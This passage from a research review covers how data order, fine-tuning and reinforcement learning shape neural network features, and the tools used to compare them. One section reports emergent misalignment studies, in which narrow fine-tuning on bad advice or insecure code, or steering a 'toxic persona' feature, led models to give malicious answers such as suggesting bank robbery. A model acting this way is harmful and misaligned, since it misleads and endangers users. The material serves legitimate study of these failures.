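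LeDoux's experiments don't isolate this mechanism, because sorting the examples also changes which ones share a batch. With about 30 pairs for each value of the first number, a, a sorted batch of 256 contains only eight or nine values of a, mostly 99 apart. At frequency 101, a step of 99 moves a around the circle by less than one degree, so nearly all the values in a batch sit at about the same angle. At frequency 2,205, the same step moves it by 40 degrees. The contents of single batches might therefore be enough to favour 101, even if the batches came in random order. LeDoux acknowledges that he didn't separate the effect of batch contents from the effect of batch order.

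He also trained the reshuffled network on only one seed, and the networks he compared did not finish with the same phase of training. Training both successful networks further with reshuffled examples would show whether their frequencies persist once the order no longer favours them.

With more data, order mattered mainly for speed. LeDoux repeated the experiment modulo 97, using 26.5% of the possible pairs and five seeds. The two fixed orders each took 230 epochs on average, and reshuffling took 253. With weaker weight decay, the differences grew. The sorted order took 1,375 epochs, the repeated random order 1,206 and reshuffling 1,776, but every method solved the task.

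LeDoux argues that Wu and colleagues couldn't have detected his effect, since they reshuffled the examples within each stage of a curriculum. But modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because any fixed order of the numbers contains some frequencies, and the network needs frequencies to solve the task. A fixed order of photographs has no comparable relation to shape or texture, so repeating it might push the network consistently but not towards anything useful.

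## Data order and fine-tuning in language models

Because a language model learns by predicting the next word, every word of a text is the label for the words before it. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all T positions.

Next-word labels separate poodles from beagles only where the words that follow them differ. After "the poodle wagged its" and "the beagle wagged its", the next word is usually "tail", so this part of the loss doesn't reward the model for representing the breed. After "the groomer trimmed the poodle's", "curls" is more likely than it would be for a beagle. For dogs, grooming guides therefore act like a finer label scheme than football reports. Developers seldom choose individual labels, but they decide which distinctions the loss rewards, and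 how often, by choosing the text sources and their proportions.

Order might also matter more for language models than for image networks, which usually train on each picture many times. Large language models typically train on their text once, so a passage directly affects training only when it comes up.

### Sorting the pretraining text

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained language models on the same text in different orders. They cut the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, code and scientific papers, into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. One order was random, and the other three sorted the samples from low to high by the average age at which people learn their words, the average frequency of their words, or the variety of their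 verbs. They trained a model with a billion weights only in the random and verb-variety orders.

Sorting by frequency puts samples full of rare words first. These are often code or structured data, which models predict easily, so this order does not necessarily start with hard text. For all three scores, higher-scoring samples tended to have a higher loss, with average correlations between 0.62 and 0.76.

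Elgaar and Amiri compared training runs using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. The measurements were 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They fitted one five-state model to the smallest network's runs under all four data orders. The runs went through the same sequence of states, or phases, under every order, but differed in how long they stayed in each. Sorting by frequency lengthened one phase, and the other two sorted orders lengthened the next. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that order changes which data a model is trained on within each phase and how long the phase lasts, but not the sequence of phases.

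This provides evidence about timing but little about features. The hidden Markov model would put two networks in the same state if their weights had the same average size and spread, even if one had learned to match brackets in code and the other to match verbs with their subjects.

Grammar tests give some evidence that data order affected what the models had learned by the end of training. The BLiMP grammar tests check whether a model gives a higher probability to an acceptable sentence than to a nearly identical unacceptable one. The table shows final accuracy on questions in which a question word stands for a missing object, and on sentences with expressions such as "at least" and "at most".

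| Weights | Object questions, random order | Object questions, verb order | "At least", random order | "At least", frequency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| 31M | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70M | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% |
| 160M | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| 410M | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

The differences between data orders are large in the small models and mostly gone at 410 million weights. They are also noisy. With random order throughout, accuracy on "at least" fell by almost ten points between the two largest models. Elgaar and Amiri also picked these tests because the orders differed on them.

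Sorting also made the smaller models more stable. Late in training, the loss of small models trained on randomly ordered data began to rise, and a few directions came to dominate their output layer. Sorting largely prevented both problems. The direction of sorting also mattered, since reversing the verb order removed the late accuracy advantage of a model with 31 million weights.

Elgaar and Amiri point out that sorting the training data changes which sources a model trains on at each stage, as well as the difficulty of the text. The frequency order puts much of the code early and much of the general web text late. The models also finished training on different text, so some of the differences on BLiMP may reflect what each model trained on last.

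### Skills that appear in the same order

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied the order in which skills appear when nobody arranges the training data. They tested checkpoints of ten existing models on 91 small tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion weights. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%.

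The models learned copying first, then tended to learn changes of case, changes of word form, translation and multi-step arithmetic, in that order. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size, although Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three before both.

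The agreement depends on how one defines when a skill appears. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as present once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold also makes the correlation depend more on task difficulty. They ranked all the tasks a model never mastered as tied for last, so two models' rankings can agree on a task simply because both models fail it.

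They also linked the timing of skills to the models' representations. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. Combined tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, so they could predict a task's curve from those of its neighbours. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This measure ignores errors in height, and some correlation is expected because most learning curves rise. Predictions from simple tasks alone had similar correlations in several models, but their average error was larger by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

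These results suggest that data and architecture mostly affect when a model acquires basic skills, and have less effect on the order in which it acquires them. This resembles the finding of Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur that different image networks learn pictures in a similar order. But the models all learned from large mixtures of broadly similar text, and Liu and colleagues didn't change the order of that text. Models that master a task at the same stage may also use different features for it. The similarity of tasks within each model can't show whether they do, because it doesn't compare features between models.

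### Suppressing syntax early in training

An older experiment, reported in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), shows that an early intervention can change which solution a language model reaches. It used BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT's attention heads determine which other words the model draws on at each position. At around 20,000 steps of normal training, some heads abruptly specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, and accuracy on BLiMP jumps soon afterwards.

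To find out whether the grammar depends on the heads, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L_words is the usual loss on hidden words, and γ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

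| Attention to grammatical links | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Discouraging the attention for 3,000 steps helped slightly, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. With longer suppression, the model found another strategy at around 6,000 steps, marked by a separate sudden drop in the loss. If the penalty ended well after that point, the specialised heads never appeared abruptly as they usually do, even though the loss and the data were now the same as in normal training. Models turned out worst when the penalty ended while they were still adopting the other strategy.

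This is stronger evidence of path dependence than the sorted text provides, because the effect lasted through a long final phase after its cause had ended. But the penalty acted directly on attention, so reordering the text might not have the same effect. The experiment also measured a mechanism more than a feature. Even when the mechanism was suppressed throughout training, accuracy on BLiMP was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so some grammatical information reached the output by another route.

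Later work looked for such transitions more widely. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kangaslahti and others, which found that sudden gains are frequent but don't show up in the average loss. They also cite PolyPythias (2025), a set of 50 further Pythia training runs whose phases were consistent across random seeds and model sizes.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a later, usually much shorter stage of training that uses new supervision. In supervised fine-tuning, the labels are still the next words, but they come from example answers that the model should imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single score for a whole answer carries much less information than a label for every word.

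A crosscoder can help show what changed. It is a sparse autoencoder that handles two models at once. For each input it computes one list of item activities fⱼ, and it uses this list to reconstruct both models' activity:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^base + b^base

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^chat + b^chat

Each item has one direction d for the original (base) model and another for the fine-tuned (chat) model. If an item's base direction has almost no length, the item seems to exist only in the chat model. A common score is

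Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)]

which is 1 for an item found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and ½ for one that is equally strong in both.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a score of 1 can be an artefact. The original crosscoder keeps its items sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖) to the loss for each item. This penalty can produce artefacts in two ways.

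One error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a feature's estimated strength in one model to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. For each model, the crosscoder's estimate s minimises (true strength − s)² + 0.4s, so it equals the true strength minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The estimates are 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Fine-tuning made an existing feature five times as strong, but Δ is 1, the value a new feature would have.

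The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two items, one for each model. If both models have a feature at strength 1, a single shared item adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate items also add 2 in total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared item. Minder and colleagues found pairs of items that had the same direction, though each item appeared exclusive to one model.

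To detect both problems, they took an item's chat direction and measured how well it explains each model's activity. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ^chat − h‖²

for the base model and for the chat model, and divided the first result by the second. In the shrinkage example the multipliers are 0.25 and 1.25, so the ratio is 0.2, which is the feature's true relative strength. An item that really exists only in the chat model should have a ratio near zero.

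They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and its chat version. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 items looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. A rule called BatchTopK worked much better. It keeps only a fixed number of the most active items in each batch and has no penalty on length. Splitting a feature into a pair of items is then wasteful, because the pair uses two places where a shared item needs one.

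Many of the remaining items were easy to understand. One responded when a user asked the model about its own experiences, another when a user stated something false, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

The items also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added items to the base model's activity, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. At the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the top BatchTopK items closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. Adding every item in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap there but only 59% over whole answers. The activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference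 over whole answers as the items did, so the dictionary leaves out much of what fine-tuning changed.

### New features or new uses

Even a genuine chat-only item needn't be a new feature. Suppose the base model has a direction that is active when it reads a story in which someone refuses a request, and after fine-tuning that direction is also active when a user asks for something harmful. Only the chat model's activity has this component on those harmful requests, so a crosscoder may give it a chat-only item. Minder and colleagues consider it a major limitation that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

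*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some dictionary items for each model by fixing their direction in the other model at zero. This makes differences easier to find, but the items are exclusive by construction, so researchers still need a separate test to check that the other model lacks the feature.

A researcher could probe the base model for the feature on a wide range of text, or add the chat model's direction to the base model and check whether the later layers respond as expected. If they do, the base model was already able to use the direction, and fine-tuning mainly changed when it becomes active. Some of the 2026 work on reinforcement learning includes the second kind of experiment.

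### What reinforcement learning changes

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies each of the base models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, one copy with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. Both methods greatly improved performance in mathematics, but they had different effects on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

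Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on models before and after fine-tuning and found that most features were about equally strong in both. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, which then stayed stable, whereas reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. However, the crosscoders used an L1 penalty, and the shrinkage it causes can make existing features look new. If supervised fine-tuning simply changes the strength of features more than reinforcement learning does, more of them would look new. The comparison of the two methods may hold, but the number of new features is unreliable.

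The methods also differ in who writes the text the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy a teacher's reasoning word by word, while reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already gives. This difference alone could explain why reinforcement learning disturbs the original features less.

The interventions are more informative. Shi and colleagues identified directions that had become more active, in every task, on questions the model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. Disabling these directions made the trained model generalise worse, and amplifying them improved the base model, including on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to find them. The base model could therefore already use these directions.

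In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activity from all the checkpoints, so each feature corresponds to the same direction throughout. They measured how much each feature changed by subtracting its average activity at the start of training from its average at the end. The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output, and only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became stronger responded mostly to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that became weaker included features for the things and units in a problem.

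When Du and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the original model's activity, without any further training, it behaved much like the trained one.

| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with added directions | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

They estimate that this recovers around 80% of the gain overall. Most of that gain came from how the answers were presented. Short training changed accuracy much less when answers were scored only on whether they were right, regardless of format. Another 2,000 steps did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy on that measure from 30.0% to 40.8%.

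Du and colleagues also collected 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each. But it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so we can infer little from this result about harder problems.

The search for new features could also have missed those that appear only in the middle of a long chain of reasoning, because the autoencoder learned from activity at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. The study therefore gives good evidence that a short run of reinforcement learning mostly changes how a small model uses its existing features, but weaker evidence that it creates no new ones.

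A change in a model's behaviour can have a very narrow internal basis. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's tool use after reinforcement learning to one crosscoder feature.

### How narrow training can have broad effects

If fine-tuning mostly draws on existing features, it can change behaviour that the new labels don't cover. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions.

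In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 questions from a single field, such as health or car maintenance, paired with wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question didn't behave this way.

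The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million items, trained on GPT-4o's activity on part of its pretraining text. They then searched in four steps:

1. Measure each item's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. Keep the 1,000 items whose activity rose the most.
3. Add each item's direction to the original model and keep those that cause malicious but coherent answers.
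4. Subtract the directions from the misaligned models and check that the malicious answers become rarer.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Several others responded to sarcasm. They propose that the model had learned about such characters from ordinary text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is one way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes bad advice about money more likely. Image networks similarly rely on whichever predictive feature is most available. The labels reward bad advice about cars and don't penalise a broader feature that produces it.

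Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A score carries too little information to specify a malicious character in detail, which supports the idea that the model already had a suitable feature. The effect was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1%.

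The toxic persona feature was sometimes more sensitive to bad training data than the model's behaviour was. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the feature was already more active, but the model gave no malicious answers in the tests. Malicious answers appeared once bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

The design can show that old features became stronger, but it can't rule out new ones, because a dictionary trained on pretraining text has no item for a feature that first arises in fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It repeated the analysis on four open models with existing dictionaries and found that only 7% to 27% of the items changed. But this was measured on 44 questions, and items for subjects that never came up would show no change even if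 fine-tuning had altered them.

Their causal results agree with OpenAI's. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. Strengthening one item in Gemma 3 27B, without bad training data, made 62% of answers misaligned. The items that changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most, so ranking items by change is a poor way to find the important ones.

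Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful items. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Activating a feature during training is therefore not enough to make a model act on it. The question-and-answer format may matter because it makes the villain's words the label for the assistant's answer, although the phrasing of machine-written text could also contribute.

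## How interpretability research should read features from different training regimes

Researchers comparing two trained networks usually start with what stands out in the networks' activity, such as the main directions of variation, the most active dictionary items or a similarity score. What stands out depends on how strong each feature is, and that strength depends on training details that may not affect what the network can do.

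### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues studied this with networks that reported several features of an input at once, each through its own output. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit. The hard feature was the parity of four others,

(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

which is 1 when an odd number of the four digits are 1. The two features were independent, and each determined exactly one output. After training, the networks reported both perfectly on new inputs.

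*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature explains around 5%. The task does not require this gap, since the output layer separates the two values of each feature in the same way.

Learning order explains part of the gap between the easy and hard features. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Training on the easy feature first changed little, because networks learn it first anyway.

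The rest of the gap comes from the many ways to compute a parity. A network may represent pieces of the calculation, such as "W and X are both 1", and a regression on the parity alone misses them. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four digits. A large gap remained when the networks had learned both features together, but it vanished when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

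The order of training therefore affected how strongly the final networks represented features, even though every network could do both tasks. This path dependence doesn't show that order changed which features were decodable or which ones the networks used.

### Frequency, position and number of values

How often a feature occurs also affects how much of the variance in a network's representations it explains. In another experiment, the networks had to output two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the inputs, and the other in 10%. The rarer features explained less variance, although the networks output all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rare features develop later because they get fewer updates. But some of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a share p of inputs has a variance of p(1 − p),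 which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Even if both moved the representation by the same distance, the rare one would contribute only about a third as much variance.

In transformers that read a sequence of letters and reported eight features of it one after another, the features reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output. The order had little effect at the end of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input.

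The number of values a feature can take also affects how much variance it explains. In transformers that answered questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained far more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, probably because each possible noun has its own output unit. This complicates comparisons of label schemes. A network with 1,000 labels may represent class differences more strongly than one with ten labels simply because it has more outputs.

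Networks don't always represent the easiest features most strongly. On pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. On pictures of three objects with two-valued labels, both architectures favoured colour and texture over shape. Dropout can cause a reversal with the Adam optimiser, but it did not with plain gradient descent. Researchers therefore have no fixed correction to apply to a network whose features are unknown.

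### How feature strength distorts an analysis

When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest principal components of a network's activity, its accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the two strongest components showed two clean clusters that matched the easy feature, so someone looking only at this plot might conclude that the network computed nothing else. With more easy features in the task, the hard one moved into still weaker components, and eventually t-SNE plots didn't show it either.

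Similarity scores have the same weakness. Suppose network A computes both features, with the easy one explaining 50% of its variance and the hard one 5%, leaving aside the remaining variance. Network B computes only the easy feature, and network C computes only the hard one. The CKA score between A and B is 0.50/√(0.50² + 0.05²), or about 0.995, while the score between A and C is about 0.10. In the experiments, two networks that both computed parities could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only single digits. This can happen because two networks can compute the same parity through different intermediate steps.

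Interventions gave a more accurate picture. For each feature, the researchers took the average difference in activity between inputs with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected for a weaker feature. The size of the change needed to flip an answer is therefore a poor guide to how important the feature is to the network's behaviour.

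Feature strength can still affect which features are used after further training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A difference in feature strength between two training regimes may therefore become a difference in causal use after further training.

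Sparse autoencoders, like principal components, favour features that explain a lot of variance. Their training minimises squared reconstruction error, so leaving out a feature that explains little variance adds little to the loss, and the dictionary may omit it.

### The argument about representation biases

*Representation biases* extends these findings to neuroscience, where researchers often compare the activity of networks with that of brains. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect and overlooks others that matter. Their example is the noise ceiling, which researchers often estimate from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Networks that computed several hard features matched networks that computed several easy ones better than they matched each other. A model can therefore reach such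 a ceiling without being able to do the task.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The system contains every intermediate result, but no simple decoder can read them. This proves that a computation doesn't need readable representations. The example is weak evidence about trained networks, though, because nothing in ordinary training rewards secrecy. Encrypted computation is also too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits may push networks towards simpler formats.

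Lampinen and colleagues consider several objections, including that "bias" is the wrong word because easy and hard features involve different computations and need different amounts of disturbance to flip. They agree that the features differ in these ways but reply that the differences still bias the conclusions researchers draw. This seems right for conclusions about importance, but feature strength may be exactly what a researcher studying robustness or later learning needs to measure.

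A similarity measure that ignored variance would not solve the problem, because it would give noise as much weight as anything else. In the network with two outputs, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer have no effect on behaviour.

Causal tests are a stronger answer, but researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to test. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another's contribution, making the first look like the only mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for behaviours that the known features don't explain.

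Evidence from large language models supports separating variance from importance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split each concept's activity into a small component, chosen for its effect on the model's words, and a remainder. The small component held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The study used proprietary models, and Shi, Li and colleagues found no replication.

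There is also evidence that variance is a better guide to a feature's importance in natural tasks than in the binary ones, which gave easy and hard features equal roles by design. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of ImageNet ResNets by Fel and colleagues, in which simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions. In a network trained on photographs, strong features may often be the important ones, but a researcher can't assume this for a particular feature.

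### Features as a catalogue

Researchers hold three broad views about what to do with features from differently trained networks. The most ambitious is that features are largely universal, so researchers could catalogue them once and reuse the catalogue. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) states the usual form of this hypothesis, that networks trained on comparable data converge on a common set of concepts and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it for image networks in *Zoom In*, and the Platonic representation hypothesis is a related claim about whole representations.

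The best recent evidence comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trains one dictionary for four language models with about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models share the dictionary's items, but each has its own encoder, which turns its activity into a list of item activities, and its own decoder, which turns the list back into activity. During training, all four models jointly determine which items are active half of the time, and a single model determines them the other half. Each model's list is also trained to reconstruct the activity of the other three.

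With one model choosing the items, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Most items served all four models about equally. Correlations between an item's activity in different models were 1.8 times as high as those for matched items from separate dictionaries. After training, the researchers could add a new model by fitting only its encoder and decoder, and reuse the existing item descriptions.

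This is good evidence that a common catalogue is practical for similar models. It is weaker evidence that training regimes don't matter, because all four models learned to predict the next word from large collections of text. The method also rewards agreement, so some of the agreement comes from the dictionary's training. The missing 2.8 points of variance could include many weak features that only one model has. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these particular models can share a dictionary.

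### Features as products of a history

Another view is that researchers can't understand a network's features without studying how they developed. Kumar and colleagues take this view of the evolved skull network, and Lampinen and colleagues call learned representations "substantially path-dependent". The strongest evidence comes from experiments where an early intervention, such as blurring pictures or suppressing attention in BERT, still has effects after a long final phase in which training is the same with or without it.

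In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features across the layers of a small vision transformer and over the course of its training. They trained it for 300 epochs on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and, in a separate run, on ten broad classes. At many checkpoints, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 960 items to each of the 12 layers.

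To follow a feature, they ranked the test images by how strongly each one activated it, then looked for a similar ranking at other layers and checkpoints. They applied the original dictionary to the new activity, searched a dictionary trained on the new activity for the best match, and kept the higher of the two correlations. They counted a feature as migrating if the centre of the layers where it was detectable moved by more than one layer.

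Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers. Where it was strongest, features moved by an average of about 2.5 layers. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, never exceeding 4% of features at any starting point. Features in the deeper layers also stabilised sooner.

Class-specific features rose from 8% of the features that the researchers classified at epoch 1 to 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300. A feature catalogue made early in training would therefore contain few of the features most closely tied to the labels.

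The study is limited evidence for path dependence. Järve and colleagues leave tests with several seeds to future work, so the pattern may differ between runs. Picking the best of 960 matches also raises the correlation by chance, just as picking the best pair of layers raises a similarity score. More fundamentally, watching a feature develop doesn't show that the final network depends on its training path. Showing that requires comparing at least two paths with the same data, as in the experiment that reversed the order of the easy and hard features.

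In the deeper layers, features of the ImageNet network responded to many classes, while features of the ten-class network were more selective. Label granularity may explain the difference, but Järve and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries may be responsible, because 960 items are too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own.

### Dictionaries as products of a method

The items in a dictionary depend on the method as well as the network, and even on the method's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired the items of two dictionaries one to one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder directions, which determine when an item is active, and once using the decoder directions,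 which determine what it contributes to the reconstruction. They counted an item as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, applied a looser rule to 96 dictionaries, counting an item as reappearing in another dictionary if any decoder direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the item's own. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens.

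| Dictionaries compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two seeds, 131,000 items | 30% of items shared |
| Pythia 160M, two seeds, 32,768 items | 42% of items shared |
| Pythia 160M, nine seeds, 32,768 items | 35% of items found in only one dictionary |
| GPT-2, 96 seeds, 16,384 items | 52% reappear in at least 95% of the others, 10% in at most 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% strict matches |
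| Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% strict matches |

The matching rules differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, and longer training made them agree more. Entries with no match in the other dictionary were often easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the closest entry in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

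Gerasimov and colleagues qualify this conclusion. They found that removing the items that reappeared in nearly every dictionary damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable items. The unstable items tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and parts of words.

The unstable items also lay in much the same subspace from one dictionary to the next. If a network represents colours in a plane, one dictionary might describe the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any point in the plane, but each direction's best match in the other dictionary has a cosine of only 0.5, so a rule that requires 0.7 finds no shared items. In artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual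 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This mechanism can explain unstable items in real models, though perhaps not all of them.

More data doesn't fully remove the problem. The share of unstable items in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues proved that two dictionaries for the same network agree in the limit of infinite data under four conditions: they have the same training objective, the data samples represent the same distribution, training finds the best solution, and only one dictionary is best, ignoring the order of its items. The colour example violates the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to dictionaries from two different networks.

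Changing the type of autoencoder can make its dictionary items more stable across seeds. In GPT-2, only 0.3% of items were unstable in an autoencoder with a penalty on activity and about 62 active items, compared with 9.8% in the usual kind with 64. But the more stable autoencoder explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%, and the same type of penalty caused the false "new" features in crosscoders. A method can produce the same error with every seed, so agreement between seeds isn't enough to show that an item belongs to the network.

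A convincing description of a feature isn't enough either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few dictionary items reappeared across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the items could still score highly. Shi and colleagues report a related control by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze or constrained parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values. Automatic descriptions scored 0.87 for these dictionaries and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

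### Where the three views conflict

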